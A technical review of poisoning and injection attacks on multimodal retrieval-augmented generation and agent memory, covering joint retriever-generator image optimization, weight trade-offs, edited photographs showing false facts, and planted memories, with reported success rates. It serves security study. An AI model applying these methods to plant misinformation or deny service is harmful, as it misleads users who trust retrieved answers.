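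Visible text can also carry an instruction to the generator, but models follow such instructions less reliably from an image than from text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, put the same commands into 191 documents as text and as page images, and told six models not to trust the documents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added the attacker's marker to its answer in 94.0% of the text cases and 47.3% of the image cases. GPT-5-nano's rate fell from 78.0% to zero. Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase in 78.0% of the image cases. Models often transcribed commands correctly but did not follow them, so illegible text can't explain all the failed attacks. Raising the font size from 20 to 32 increased Qwen's compliance rate by more than 25 percentage points, but larger type is also easier for a person to spot.

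### Newer retrievers

Most current page retrievers keep MaxSim and change other parts of the system. *LITTA* (Kim, 2026) compared 12 retrievers on textbooks, pharmaceutical documents and industrial manuals, and a late-interaction model, Nemotron ColEmbed V2, had the highest average. Its page vectors have 3,072 dimensions instead of 128. This may give an attacker less extra room than the numbers suggest, because *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings for Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) reports that the vectors of a genuine page lie close to a surface of about six dimensions in Nemotron and five in ColPali.

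The larger change is that several methods now store fewer patch vectors by merging or discarding them, and the one in *Generative Late-Interaction Embeddings* searches with as few as two per page. Discarding redundant background patches might remove a poisoned border, and merging might average a poisoned patch with harmless neighbors, but a patch unlike all the others could survive both. *DocPC* (2026) encodes a whole multi-page document at once, which would mix a planted page with the pages around it. None of the works discussed here measures these effects.

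Kim's own method rewrites each question in several ways, searches with every version, and adds $1/(60+r)$ to a page's score for each result list on which it has rank $r$. With three lists, a page that ranks first on one and is missing from the others scores 0.016, while a page that ranks tenth on all three scores 0.043. This should weaken a page tuned to one exact wording, though Zhuang and colleagues' planted pages already covered ten wordings of each question.

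*One Pic is All it Takes* attacked ColPali 1.3 and GME, a newer single-vector retriever, and its image meant for all questions never ranked first on either model. The attack limited pixel changes to 8/255 and the image also had to control the generator, so its failure doesn't show that the newer models are safer. It suggests that late interaction isn't the only source of resistance, since GME doesn't use it. Both models were outside the top 25 on the ViDoRe leaderboard in May 2025. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) attacks a more recent retriever, ColQwen3.5, but it reconstructs private pages from a stolen index and doesn't test planted ones.

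## One image optimized for retrieval and generation together

Zhuang and colleagues' planted pages only had to rank well. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues study the harder case, in which a single image must both rank well and make the generator give the attacker's answer. The experiments in the paper's first version and its revised journal version differ in places.

### The joint loss

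Let $I$ be the page the attacker starts from and $\delta$ the change to its pixels. Shereen and colleagues look for the change that minimizes a weighted sum of two losses, which are numbers that fall as the attack gets closer to its goals:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda_R\,\mathcal L_R(I+\delta)+\lambda_G\,\mathcal L_G(I+\delta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

$\mathcal L_R$ is the retrieval loss, $\mathcal L_G$ is the generation loss, and the weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$ set how much each one counts. The attacker has a sample of likely questions and divides it into target questions $Q^+$ and other questions $Q^-$. With $S$ for the retriever's similarity score, the retrieval loss is

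$$\mathcal L_R=\sum_{q\in Q^+}\big(1-S(q,I+\delta)\big)-\sum_{q\in Q^-}\big(1-S(q,I+\delta)\big)$$

The sum over $Q^+$ falls as the page moves closer to the target questions. The sum over $Q^-$ has a minus sign, so the loss also falls as the page moves away from all the other questions. If the target is the question about the lighthouse door, the second sum helps keep the page from appearing when a visitor asks about opening hours. Neither sum is an average, so the relative number of target and other questions also affects how much each sum contributes to the loss.

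The generation loss covers all the questions:

$$\mathcal L_G=\sum_{q\in Q^+\cup\, Q^-}\mathrm{CE}\big(M(q,\,Z\cup\{I+\delta\}),\,a^*_q\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the generator $M$ assigns to the answer $a^*_q$. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. For a target question, $a^*_q$ is the attacker's answer. For any other question, it is the correct answer, so that the generator still answers correctly if the retriever returns the poisoned page by accident. $Z$ is the other $k-1$ pages in the generator's input, which the attacker draws at random from pages they already have.

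The universal version of the attack treats every question as a target, so neither precaution applies. In either version, the attacker needs white-box access to the retriever and the generator, a set of questions with correct answers, and a tenth of the collection's pages.

*Agent Smith* (2024) describes an earlier loss of this kind, for groups of agents that retrieve images while talking to each other. One of its three terms raises the planted image's similarity to the texts the agents search with. The other two make one agent ask a harmful question and another answer it harmfully.

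### One step of the optimization

Shereen and colleagues start from an arbitrary page that answers none of the questions and modify it with projected gradient descent, the method behind the hub images. Unlike the hub images, this page needs two gradients at each step. For a batch of eight questions, they run the page through the retriever and backpropagate to find how a small change to each pixel would affect the retrieval loss. They compute the generation gradient the same way through the generator, which receives the question and the page. They then update the pixels using a weighted sum of the two gradients.

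The retriever and the generator often receive different versions of the image. The CLIP model that Ha and colleagues attacked shrinks every image to 336 pixels a side, while many generators accept larger images or cut them into tiles. An attacker can keep one master copy and include each model's resizing in the gradient calculation. This works because resizing is mostly a weighted average of neighboring pixels. Averaging can even reduce the conflict between retrieval and generation. A fine pattern of lighter and darker pixels cancels out in the small copy but survives in the larger one, so in principle it could steer the generator without affecting retrieval. However, an image tuned to one way of resizing may fail under another.

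The retriever's and generator's gradients are easier to combine for images than for text, because both refer to the same pixels of the master copy. Retrievers and generators split text into different tokens, so their gradients don't line up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Joint-GCG*, 2025) had to train a network that maps one model's vocabulary onto the other's, then match the gradients character by character, before they could add them.

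The first version of *One Pic is All it Takes* runs for 500 steps even if the attack succeeds earlier, and the step size gradually shrinks to a tenth of its initial value. Ha and colleagues also fix the number of steps in advance, at 1,000 to 3,000 for their three-part loss. Each of their attacks took up to an hour and used up to three high-end GPUs, one for each model. Because memory was limited, they had to process one question at a time in the reranker and the generator.

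### When the two gradients conflict

Suppose the planted page has only four pixels, and each can be raised or lowered by 8 levels. Its similarity to the lighthouse question is 0.20, and it needs more than 0.28 to be retrieved. If the generator receives the page, it gives the attacker's answer with a probability of 0.9% (a natural logarithm of −4.7). The table shows made-up effects of raising each pixel by 8. Lowering a pixel has the opposite effect.

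| Pixel | Change in similarity | Change in log-probability of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.06 | +2.0 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.03 | −2.0 |
| 4 | +0.01 | +0.3 |

Raising pixels 1 and 4 helps both retrieval and generation. Raising pixels 2 and 3 helps retrieval but hurts generation, so whether raising either one lowers the total loss depends on the weights. Raising pixel 2 lowers it only if $0.05\lambda_R$ is greater than $0.2\lambda_G$, so $\lambda_R$ must be more than four times $\lambda_G$. For pixel 3, $\lambda_R$ must be more than 67 times $\lambda_G$.

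| $\lambda_R:\lambda_G$ | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Similarity | Probability of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | Lowered | Lowered | 0.19 | 82% |
| 10 : 1 | Raised | Lowered | 0.29 | 55% |
| 100 : 1 | Raised | Raised | 0.35 | 1% |

At a weight ratio of 2:1, the page would mislead the generator, but the retriever doesn't return it. At 100:1, the retriever returns it, but the generator ignores the false answer. Only the middle setting both gets the page retrieved and misleads the generator. If the pixels could change by only 4 levels, every effect would be half as large. The similarity could then reach at most 0.275, and no choice of weights would get the page retrieved.

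The example also shows that the loss keeps rewarding higher similarity past 0.28, even if generation gets worse. With only one planted page, similarity above that point has no further benefit. Wang and colleagues address this problem for text by adjusting the weight during the search according to how securely the planted document ranks among the retrieved ones.

### Choosing the weights

Shereen and colleagues set $\lambda_R=2$ and $\lambda_G=1$. *Agent Smith* tests retrieval weights from 0.5 to 8. These weights mean little on their own because their effect depends on the scale of each loss.

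Ha and colleagues provide the most detailed test of the weights. They ran the three-part version of their global attack with 14 combinations of retriever, reranker and generator weights, each summing to 1. Qwen-VL-Chat was both reranker and generator, and the questions came from MMQA. Without a reranker, the attack cut accuracy from 56.0% to between 0.8% and 7.2%. The attack did worst with the largest generator weight, 0.7, and a retriever weight of only 0.1. With those weights, the system still retrieved the correct item for 12.0% of questions, compared with 4.0% or fewer for the other combinations. We would expect this kind of failure from the four-pixel example.

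Ha and colleagues conclude that the attack is not sensitive to the weights. This holds without a reranker, but with a reranker that saw only images, accuracy after the attack ranged from 0.8% to 31.2%, compared with 46.4% before it. Those two extremes came from nearly identical weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Chance may therefore matter as much as the weights, since each image starts as random noise. An attacker with full access could run the optimization several times and keep the best image.

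Reweighting did not make the attack work when LLaVA was the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat was the generator. On MMQA, Ha and colleagues gave the reranker 90% of the weight and the generator 2%, but the generator still received the correct item for 60.0% to 72.0% of questions. They suspect the optimization is harder when the two models represent images differently. This is plausible because a single model used for both roles processes the planted image the same way each time.

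### The universal attack

The universal attack by Shereen and colleagues is a denial of service that aims to make the generator answer every user's question with "I will not reply to you!"

They tested it on two collections from the ViDoRe benchmark. One has 100 questions and 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. The other has 52 questions and 1,538 pages of restaurant companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. They optimized each image on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, about 20 for the first collection and 11 for the second. The retrievers were a large CLIP model, GME and ColPali 1.3. The generators were SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL, both with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the paper's revised version adds InternVL3-2B, which is similarly small. By default, the system passed only the top-ranked page to the generator.

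The AI figures in the table come from the first version of the paper, and the ESG figures come from the revised version. Ranges show how the result varied with the generator the attack targeted.

| Retriever | Correct page first before the attack (AI) | Planted page first (AI) | Planted page in top five (AI) | Planted page first (ESG) | Planted page in top five (ESG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 100% | 71–73% | 96–98% |
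| ColPali | 66% | 0% | 10% | 4–5% | 5–7% |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 25–35% | 0% | 9–13% |

The attack worked on CLIP and failed on the two retrievers that are good at finding document pages. Even before the attack, CLIP ranked the correct page first for only 21% of the AI questions, so a company that needs to search documents would have little reason to choose it. The success on CLIP is more relevant to photo collections, where CLIP-type models are common, than to the document indexes that the paper is about.

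Changing the generator's output was much easier. Shereen and colleagues tested this separately by giving the generator only the planted page. On the AI collection, the generator gave the exact refusal for every test question in five of the six combinations of retriever and generator. The image built for ColPali and SmolVLM produced the refusal for only 5% of questions, and it also never ranked first. A constant reply is probably an easy target because the generator can ignore the question. For GME, and for ColPali with Qwen2.5-VL, the planted page would have made the generator refuse every time, but it had no effect on the AI test questions because the retriever never ranked it first.

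### The targeted attack

The targeted attack spreads misinformation on chosen questions and does not affect others. Shereen and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the false answers and tried three versions of the attack, targeting one question, five similar questions with the same false answer, or two questions with a different false answer for each.

The table shows the first version's results on the AI collection with SmolVLM as generator. "Retrieved" is the share of target questions for which the planted page ranked first. "Answer match" is the embedding similarity between the generator's reply and the false answer when the generator receives only the planted page. A match of 1 means the two answers are practically identical, and a match near 0 means they are unrelated.

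| Target | CLIP: retrieved | CLIP: answer match | ColPali: retrieved | ColPali: answer match | GME: retrieved | GME: answer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 100% | 0.98 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Five questions, one answer | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.10 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Two questions, two answers | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.53 | 50% | 1.00 |

The attack met both conditions on every retriever when it targeted one question, but with more questions it fully met only one condition on ColPali and GME. The images for ColPali always ranked first but did not reliably make the generator give the false answers, while those for GME controlled the generator's answers but were not retrieved for some questions. The 0.53 for ColPali would fit an image that produced only one of the two false answers.

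The same loss weights may have affected the two retrievers differently. GME's cosine similarity is at most 1, but ColPali's MaxSim adds up one score per token, so a question of 15 tokens can score up to 15. Unless Shereen and colleagues rescaled this score, the retrieval loss would count far more for ColPali than for GME, much as in the 100 : 1 row of the example. A larger generation weight might then have given better results on ColPali. Shereen and colleagues don't report tuning the weights separately for each retriever.

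These percentages also come from very few questions. In the first version, the single-question test used only the first question in the collection, so 100% means one success out of one. The revised version reports a 60% retrieval rate for ColPali on the AI collection, which suggests that the original question was easy. On the ESG collection, the planted page ranked first for every target question with all three retrievers, but the average answer match was 0.40 to 0.46 for ColPali, compared with 0.78 to 1.00 for the other two.

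In the first version's tests, planted pages never ranked first for a question outside the target group. The $Q^-$ sum in the retrieval loss is meant to prevent this, but the published experiments don't include a run without it, so its effect is unclear. Images that GPT-4o generated without any such precaution didn't rank first for other questions either. A page aimed at a few questions may have little chance of outranking the correct page for others, even without the sum.

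Misinformation is a more serious risk for document indexes than denial of service. Misinformation attacks worked at least partly on the retrievers that companies would use, and a false answer to one question is harder to notice than a system that refuses to answer anything.

### Pixel budget and scoring method

Shereen and colleagues chose the limit of 8/255 after testing several limits with CLIP and SmolVLM. From 8/255 upward, the attack met both conditions almost perfectly and did about as well on test questions as on training questions. At 8/255, the altered page is nearly indistinguishable from the original. Shereen and colleagues left the effect of compression and similar processing to future work.

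This budget study covers only the retriever that was easiest to attack. A larger budget might have helped on ColPali and GME, as it would in the four-pixel example. Zhuang and colleagues put no limit on pixel changes and got a page to rank first for about 10% of unseen Wikipedia questions on an earlier ColPali. This suggests that the budget is only part of the explanation.

ColPali's scoring method, MaxSim, may also contribute to its resistance. Shereen and colleagues reran the universal attack with three alternatives to MaxSim. When the score averaged the similarities instead of taking the maximum, the planted page ranked first for 25% of questions. With a softened maximum, it ranked first for 5% or 15%, depending on whether the model's input included text along with the page. With a single averaged vector per page, the rate was 5%. Their conclusion that MaxSim is partly responsible is reasonable,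 but the rates probably come from only about 20 test questions, so 5% would be one question. Even 25% is far below the attack's 100% on CLIP.

Their other explanation concerns where the questions lie in the embedding space. In two-dimensional maps, CLIP's questions form a tight cluster away from the pages, while those of ColPali and GME are mixed with the pages. If the questions have no common region, no single image can be close to all of them. This agrees with the hub attacks of Zhang and colleagues, which depended on the same gap between text and images. Two-dimensional maps can distort distances, though. For GME, which gives each question a single vector, a more direct test would be the length of the questions' centroid, because it caps a hub image's average similarity to the questions.

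### Joint, sequential and divided attacks

An attacker could instead optimize the image for retrieval first and for generation afterwards. In the four-pixel example, the retrieval stage would raise all four pixels and bring the similarity to 0.35. A generation stage that ignored retrieval would then lower pixels 2 and 3, and the similarity would drop back to its starting value of 0.19.

Text attacks can limit this problem by using separate words for each goal. In *Phantom* (2024), the attacker first builds a string that gets the document retrieved, then another that makes the generator carry out a command. Adding the second string still changes the embedding of the whole document, and Wang and colleagues note that this approach sometimes led to retrieval failures. On text, their joint method had an attack success rate 5% higher on average than earlier methods, and at most 25% higher. Neither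 Shereen and colleagues nor Ha and colleagues optimized the same image both jointly and in sequence, so the size of the benefit for images is unknown.

When a system stores captions, the attacker can divide the work between image and text, as in the five-entry version of the global attack by Ha and colleagues. The attack worked as well when they replaced the caption with any of five others that claimed relevance, perhaps because the five entries already filled the reranker's shortlist. They didn't compare this division with joint optimization using the same number of entries.

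Attacks on agent memory can also use separate components to retrieve the poisoned content and to influence the agent. *MemVenom* (2026) attacks web-browsing agents with an optimized trigger that makes the agent recall a planted memory, and the evidence stored in that memory then changes what the agent does. The stored evidence doesn't have to ensure retrieval by itself, but the attack works only when the trigger appears.

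For a single question, an attacker may not need optimization. Shereen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to generate an image for the same question and false answer. Its images ranked first on all three retrievers, with an answer match of 0.79 to 1.00, compared with 0.98 to 1.00 for the optimized images. With two questions and two answers, the GPT-4o image had a better answer match than the optimized one in the ColPali test (0.73 against 0.53), although ColPali never ranked it first. With five questions, the generated images ranked first for only 20% to 40% of them and had practically no effect on the answers. Joint optimization therefore helps most clearly when one page has to work for several questions or look like an ordinary page.

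## Edited images that show false facts

Shereen and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate images for an attack that needed no access to the target system, but the images relied on text written in them. *Vis-Poison*, the attack by Liang and colleagues, takes a real photograph that answers the question and changes the detail the answer depends on, without adding text or optimized noise.

Liang and colleagues edit a photograph instead of generating an image because a generator may lose the traits that identify the subject. Asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a species of hummingbird, it might draw a generic blue bird. An edited photograph keeps almost everything that made the original relevant.

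### Planner, editor and verifier

Suppose the attacker wants the museum's system to answer that the lighthouse door is red. A vision-language model called the planner receives the question, the false answer and a genuine photograph with a green door. It writes an instruction stating what to change, where it is and what must stay the same. The goal is the smallest edit that makes the false answer true in the image. The planner may change lettering that belongs to the scene, such as a shop sign, but may not add captions or floating words.

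An image-editing model, the editor, then carries out the instruction. The verifier, another vision-language model, checks whether the result clearly supports the false answer. If it doesn't, the verifier explains why, and the planner revises its instruction. With $I^c$ for the genuine photograph, $e$ for the instruction, $\tilde I$ for the edited picture, $v$ for the verdict and $f$ for the feedback, one round is

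$$e=M_{\text{plan}}(q,a^{*},I^{c},f),\qquad \tilde I=M_{\text{edit}}(I^{c},e),\qquad (v,f)=M_{\text{verify}}(q,a^{*},\tilde I)$$

The loop can run for several rounds, but Liang and colleagues built their test images with only one, so the verifier acted as a filter and the planner never revised anything. They used the open model Gemma 4-31B as planner and verifier and to write the false answers, and FLUX.2 [klein] 9B to edit the images. Everything ran on a single consumer graphics card.

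The verifier accepted 4,416 edits for 6,046 questions, or 73%. In a separate test on 180 questions, replacing the planner with a fixed template lowered the acceptance rate from 74.4% to 58.3%.

### Why a caption misses the detail

A captioning model has to summarize a whole picture in a few words before anyone asks a question about it. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with Qwen3-VL-4B and a photograph of a rooster. The model's attention goes mainly to the whole picture when it writes a caption, but moves to the feet when it is asked how many toes a rooster has.

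That example is a single picture, but other work confirms that captions lose details. Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, replaced the images in agent memories with machine-written captions. Of the memories that had held enough information to answer a question, only 60.8% to 67.3% still did. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, found that even strong commercial models lost 9.2% to 16.4% in accuracy when captions replaced the images. *CaptionQA* used detailed captions, whereas *Vis-Poison* uses a prompt for a concise summary, which probably leaves out more.

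The omission helps the attacker get past a check that reads only the caption. (Most of the planted images passed the text and image filters that Liang and colleagues tried.) The omission matters less for retrieval. A question about a door's color doesn't name the color, so a caption that mentions a red door should match the question about as well as one that mentions a green door.

Liang and colleagues measured how far edits move pictures in the search index by comparing 180 edited photographs with their originals. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was below 0.2 for 88.3% of the pairs under caption-based retrieval and 98.9% under shared-embedding retrieval. Most edited pictures therefore stay near their originals, though a much smaller difference can decide which of two images with close scores ranks first.

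### Questions and corpora

The questions come from WebQA and are about visible details of real places, animals and objects. According to *WebQA* (2021), 44% of its image-based questions need two or more sources. Liang and colleagues dropped questions that involve several images, so their results don't cover comparisons such as which of two towers has more windows.

They then had Gemma 4-31B and a Qwen model answer each question without a picture. They labeled questions that both models answered correctly "easy" and those that both got wrong "hard", and discarded the rest. They drew 70 easy and 70 hard cases from the verified edits for each of nine types of edit, for a total of 1,260. They planted each image among 1,000, 10,000 or 30,000 photographs from MS COCO or Flickr30k, two collections of everyday scenes. The system returned one image, and the generator received it without a caption.

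These corpora make retrieval easier than it would be in an encyclopedia's image archive. Few everyday snapshots closely match a question about the gutters of a named pub in Chester. *MuRAG* (2022) describes harder material in WebQA: distractors chosen to resemble the right source, and a version that searches 1.1 million texts and images from Wikipedia. Liang and colleagues also don't mention adding the original photographs to the corpus. If they left them out, the edited copy never had to outrank the original, as the red-door image must in the lighthouse example.

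### Retrieval and end-to-end success

The table shows how often the planted image ranked first with the best and worst component in each pipeline.

| Pipeline | Component | COCO, 1,000 images | COCO, 10,000 | COCO, 30,000 | Flickr30k, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-based | Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes captions | 92.8% | 85.2% | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| Caption-based | Llama 4 Scout writes captions | 81.1% | 65.1% | 57.2% | 67.0% |
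| Shared-embedding | Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 94.6% | 88.6% | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Shared-embedding | CLIP (a small version) | 88.7% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 70.9% |

Better components made the attack easier, because a captioner that describes images well also describes the planted one well. The attack's success rate fell as the corpus grew and was still falling at 30,000 images, so an index of millions would probably return the planted image less often.

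For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the retrieval rate by the generation rate came close to the measured end-to-end rate. The same check works for all six generators together. They gave the attacker's answer for 69.8% of the planted images on average, and the strongest shared-embedding retriever found 84.05% of those images among 30,000 COCO photographs:

$$0.8405\times0.698\approx0.587$$

The best measured end-to-end rates for that pipeline and collection ran from 57.14% to 61.19% across the six generators, with an average of 58.5%.

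Across both pipelines and both 30,000-image collections, end-to-end success ranged from 40.16% to 65.40%. Most of that spread comes from retrieval, where rates ranged from 57.2% to 88.0%, while the generators' rates ranged only from 68.1% to 73.1%.

All these rates count only edits that passed the verifier. On 180 unfiltered edits, GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer for 60.0%, compared with 73.9% for the 134 that passed. Using 60% in the calculation above gives an end-to-end rate of about 50%. The verified rates are a reasonable measure for an attacker who can choose among many questions, because they can run the verifier on their own computer and discard failed edits. An attacker who needs a false answer to one particular question has roughly a one-in-four chance of having no usable image after the first round.

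Gemma 4-31B also judged whether each answer matched the attacker's, so one model planned the edits, approved them and scored the results. Liang and colleagues used the same model throughout to keep the standard consistent, and compared samples of its judgments with human ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for matching answers to the attacker's but only 0.73 for approving edits. The lower agreement on edits is less of a concern because pictures that Gemma approved but that don't clearly show the false fact should fail more often against the generators, which would make the attack look weaker.

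### Which edits work best

The generation rate depended heavily on the type of edit. Each figure below averages six generators over 140 images.

| Edit | Attacker's answer given | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 86.9% | A pub's red downspouts become black |
| Replacement | 83.0% | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book |
| Sign | 78.6% | A sign reading "Tropical Isle" reads "Bourbon Street" |
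| Surface | 76.3% | The spiral on a mantis's back becomes a star |
| Person | 74.0% | Three medalists have facial hair instead of two |
| Shape | 59.2% | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body |
| Scene | 58.7% | Spotlights light an arch from above instead of at the base |
| Count | 58.0% | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd number |
| Layout | 53.9% | A station clock moves from the top middle to the far left |

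Sampling each edit type equally slightly understates how well the attack works. Color edits make up 23.5% of the verified edits but only a ninth of the test cases. Weighting each type by its share of the verified edits raises the average from 69.8% to about 73%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the weaker edits demand more precise spatial, numerical or structural reasoning. For counts, the generator may also give the usual number without counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and one edited to change a familiar number, for example by giving a rabbit four ears. Accuracy averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, where people scored 97.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%.

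Their results also suggest that an attacker who wants to change a count would add objects or parts rather than remove them. The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when the edit removed something, such as a leg from a four-legged animal, and in 22% to 36% when it added something.

### False pictures against known answers

An attack can succeed because the generator has no idea of the answer or because the picture displaces a correct one. To separate these cases, Liang and colleagues first asked each generator the question without a picture and treated a correct reply as a sign that it knew the answer. The poison override rate is the share of those questions for which it gives the attacker's answer once it receives the planted image $I^p$:

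$$\text{POR}=P\big(M(q,\{I^{p}\})\sim a^{*}\ \big|\ M(q)\sim a\big)$$

Here $a$ is the correct answer, and $\sim$ means that two answers agree in meaning. Among questions that the generator got wrong without a picture, the poison induction rate is the share for which it gives the attacker's answer with the planted image, and the clean help rate is the share for which it answers correctly with the genuine photograph.

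| Average over six generators | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a picture | 78.1% | 20.6% | 49.3% |
| Correct with the genuine photograph | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.6% |
| Attacker's answer with the planted image | 63.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| Override rate | 60.6% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

The planted image therefore overrode a correct answer in about 62% of cases. The averages imply an induction rate of about 77%, so knowing the answer helped by only about 15 percentage points. When the generators had missed an easy question, the genuine photograph helped more often than the false one misled. On hard questions they had missed, it helped less often than the false one misled.

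Two features of the test probably inflate the override rate. First, some questions have only two plausible answers, such as longer or shorter, so a model can guess correctly and be counted as knowing the answer. The 60.6% rate for easy questions is more reliable because two other models had also answered those correctly. Second, the prompt tells the generator to answer based on the retrieved image. Many RAG systems give similar instructions, but a generator that follows them hasn't necessarily weighed the image against what it learned in training.

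Two experiments suggest that pictures can override answers that models already know, even without such an instruction. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recolored everyday objects and asked three 7-billion-parameter models what color most such objects are. Seeing a blue strawberry should not change the answer, but LLaVA-Next's accuracy fell from 84.2% with ordinary pictures to 37.9% with recolored ones, and Qwen2-VL's fell from 87.1% to 47.5%. They also decoded LLaVA-Next's intermediate layers and found that the usual color gained probability in the middle to late layers before the pictured color overtook it at the end.

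Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, had two models complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". They kept only the cases in which a model gave the commonsense ending without a picture. When they added a picture that contradicted this ending, such as a wolf howling at the sun, one model gave the commonsense ending in only 27% of cases and the other in 24%. They traced the conflict between the picture and commonsense knowledge to a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence the next word. They could push the answer either way by changing how strongly 20 heads on each side of the conflict weighted the picture or the text.

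These findings seem to contradict *CounterCount*, in which models often gave the usual number instead of the one pictured. The kind of detail explains part of the difference, since a model can recognize a color directly but has to locate and count legs. The strength of the expectation probably matters too. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for 73% of edited insect pictures but only 9% of edited housing pictures, perhaps because houses vary so much. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of the same effect, in which five leading models averaged 17.05% accuracy on altered versions of well-known subjects, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. An attacker would therefore do better to alter a detail of one particular building, such as a pub's gutters, than the number of legs on a dog.

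These studies count it as an error when a model doesn't follow an edited picture, but in a RAG system this habit gives some protection against a planted image. That protection may weaken as models improve. In most of the open model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, larger models followed the edited picture more often, and letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on such pictures by 3.8 points.

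### When the generator receives other evidence

In the main tests, the generator received only one image, so nothing contradicted the false detail. Liang and colleagues also took 180 cases in which the planted image ranked first and gave the generator the top three images instead. The rate at which it gave the attacker's answer fell from 70.6% to 63.1%. The other two images were COCO photographs, which would rarely show the subject of the question, so they probably lowered the rate more by distracting the generator than by correcting the false detail.

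Text that answers the question seems to be a much stronger check. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) gave generators several text passages and one image for each of 110 factual questions. It corrupted the image in seven ways, including editing the scene to show something false. When the text was correct, the corrupted images changed the answers' average factual-support score by at most 2.6 points out of 100. False text with a correct image lowered the score by up to 42.4 points.

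Eletter and colleagues chose questions that text can answer, such as where and when Tokyo Disneyland opened, and they caution that tasks that depend on visual detail may give different results. Few corpora describe such details in text, for example the color of a pub's downspouts.

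## How memory formats decide whether an image keeps working

An image in a corpus usually stays as its owner stored it, but an agent often converts an image to another format when saving it to memory. An attack that works on the day the image arrives may therefore fail in the next session or continue in another form. The outcome depends partly on whether the payload is pixel noise (the faint, optimized change that the hub attacks use), visible text (wording that a person could read in the image), or false visual content (a wrong detail or scene, such as the red lighthouse door).

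### Forms in which a memory keeps a picture

The simplest memory format stores the raw image and gives it to the generator again later. Most image memories add an embedding and a pointer to the image file. The search compares embeddings, and the generator uses the pointer to load the image. If the pointer leads to an outside website, the site's owner, or someone who buys its expired domain, can replace the image without changing the stored embedding.

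A memory can also keep only a caption or summary, such as "The user photographed a lighthouse with a green door." The text-based systems in *H2HMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory for conversations between people, replace the pictures with GPT-4o captions. A graph memory stores each entry as a node linked to related nodes, and a node can hold the picture or only text about it. An agent may also write a rule about the user's preferences in a text file that it loads in every session.

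Text is compact and easy to search, but it loses image details that users ask about. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) cites a test from the MemLens benchmark in which removing the images cut two frontier models' accuracy to below 2% on questions whose evidence included an image. These questions made up 80.4% of the benchmark. *DMV-Bench* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) hid small cues in product photographs on a simulated shopping site and asked agents to recall them sessions later. Agents whose memory held both visual and verbal records did better than those with captions alone. Designers therefore have good reasons to keep the images, but doing so also keeps any noise in the pixels.

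### Choosing a false memory

Bouzidi and colleagues' attack, which they call LUCID, makes one photograph pass for another. It first has to choose the other photograph, called the target. The candidates come from ShareGPT4V-100K, a public collection of pictures with detailed machine-written captions. For a question $q$ with correct answer $a$, each candidate $p$ receives a score:

$$S(p)=1.0\,\Phi_R(p,q)+2.0\,\Phi_{\text{contra}}(p,q)-0.5\,\Phi_C(p,a)$$

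$\Phi_R$ estimates how well a stored turn with this picture would match the question. $\Phi_{\text{contra}}$ measures whether the candidate's caption $c_p$ is closer to a wrong answer than to the right one:

$$\Phi_{\text{contra}}(p,q)=\max_{s\in\mathcal A(q)}\mathrm{sim}(c_p,s)-\mathrm{sim}(c_p,a)$$

A small language model generates $\mathcal A(q)$, a list of up to five wrong answers. The third term, $\Phi_C$, penalizes captions that resemble the correct answer. Contradiction has the largest weight because a picture that ranks well but suggests no wrong answer does no harm. A filter also rejects captions that contain the correct answer or fail to name a wrong one. If a user once shared a photograph of a cocker spaniel called Milo, the target might be a Brittany spaniel.

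This step uses the victim's question, its correct answer and the text of the conversation, all of which a real attacker would have to guess. That is hard to reconcile with Bouzidi and colleagues' threat model, in which the attacker knows nothing about the memory's contents.

### Altering an old turn or planting a new one

LUCID has two modes, poisoning and injection. In poisoning, the attacker alters the picture in an existing turn of the conversation and leaves the surrounding text alone. For example, the agent still remembers that the user asked about a dog, but with the wrong breed. In injection, the attacker puts the altered picture in a new turn on a topic the conversation has not covered, so nothing in memory contradicts it.

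The injection tests cover place names, exercise after surgery, food allergies and document authorship. In one example, the user photographs pesto pasta with Parmesan, and the target is a bowl of fresh fruit. The user later mentions a dairy allergy and asks whether the dish in the photograph is safe, and the attacker wants the agent to say yes. A language model wrote these questions from the target's caption, which helps the attack because the questions fit the planted content.

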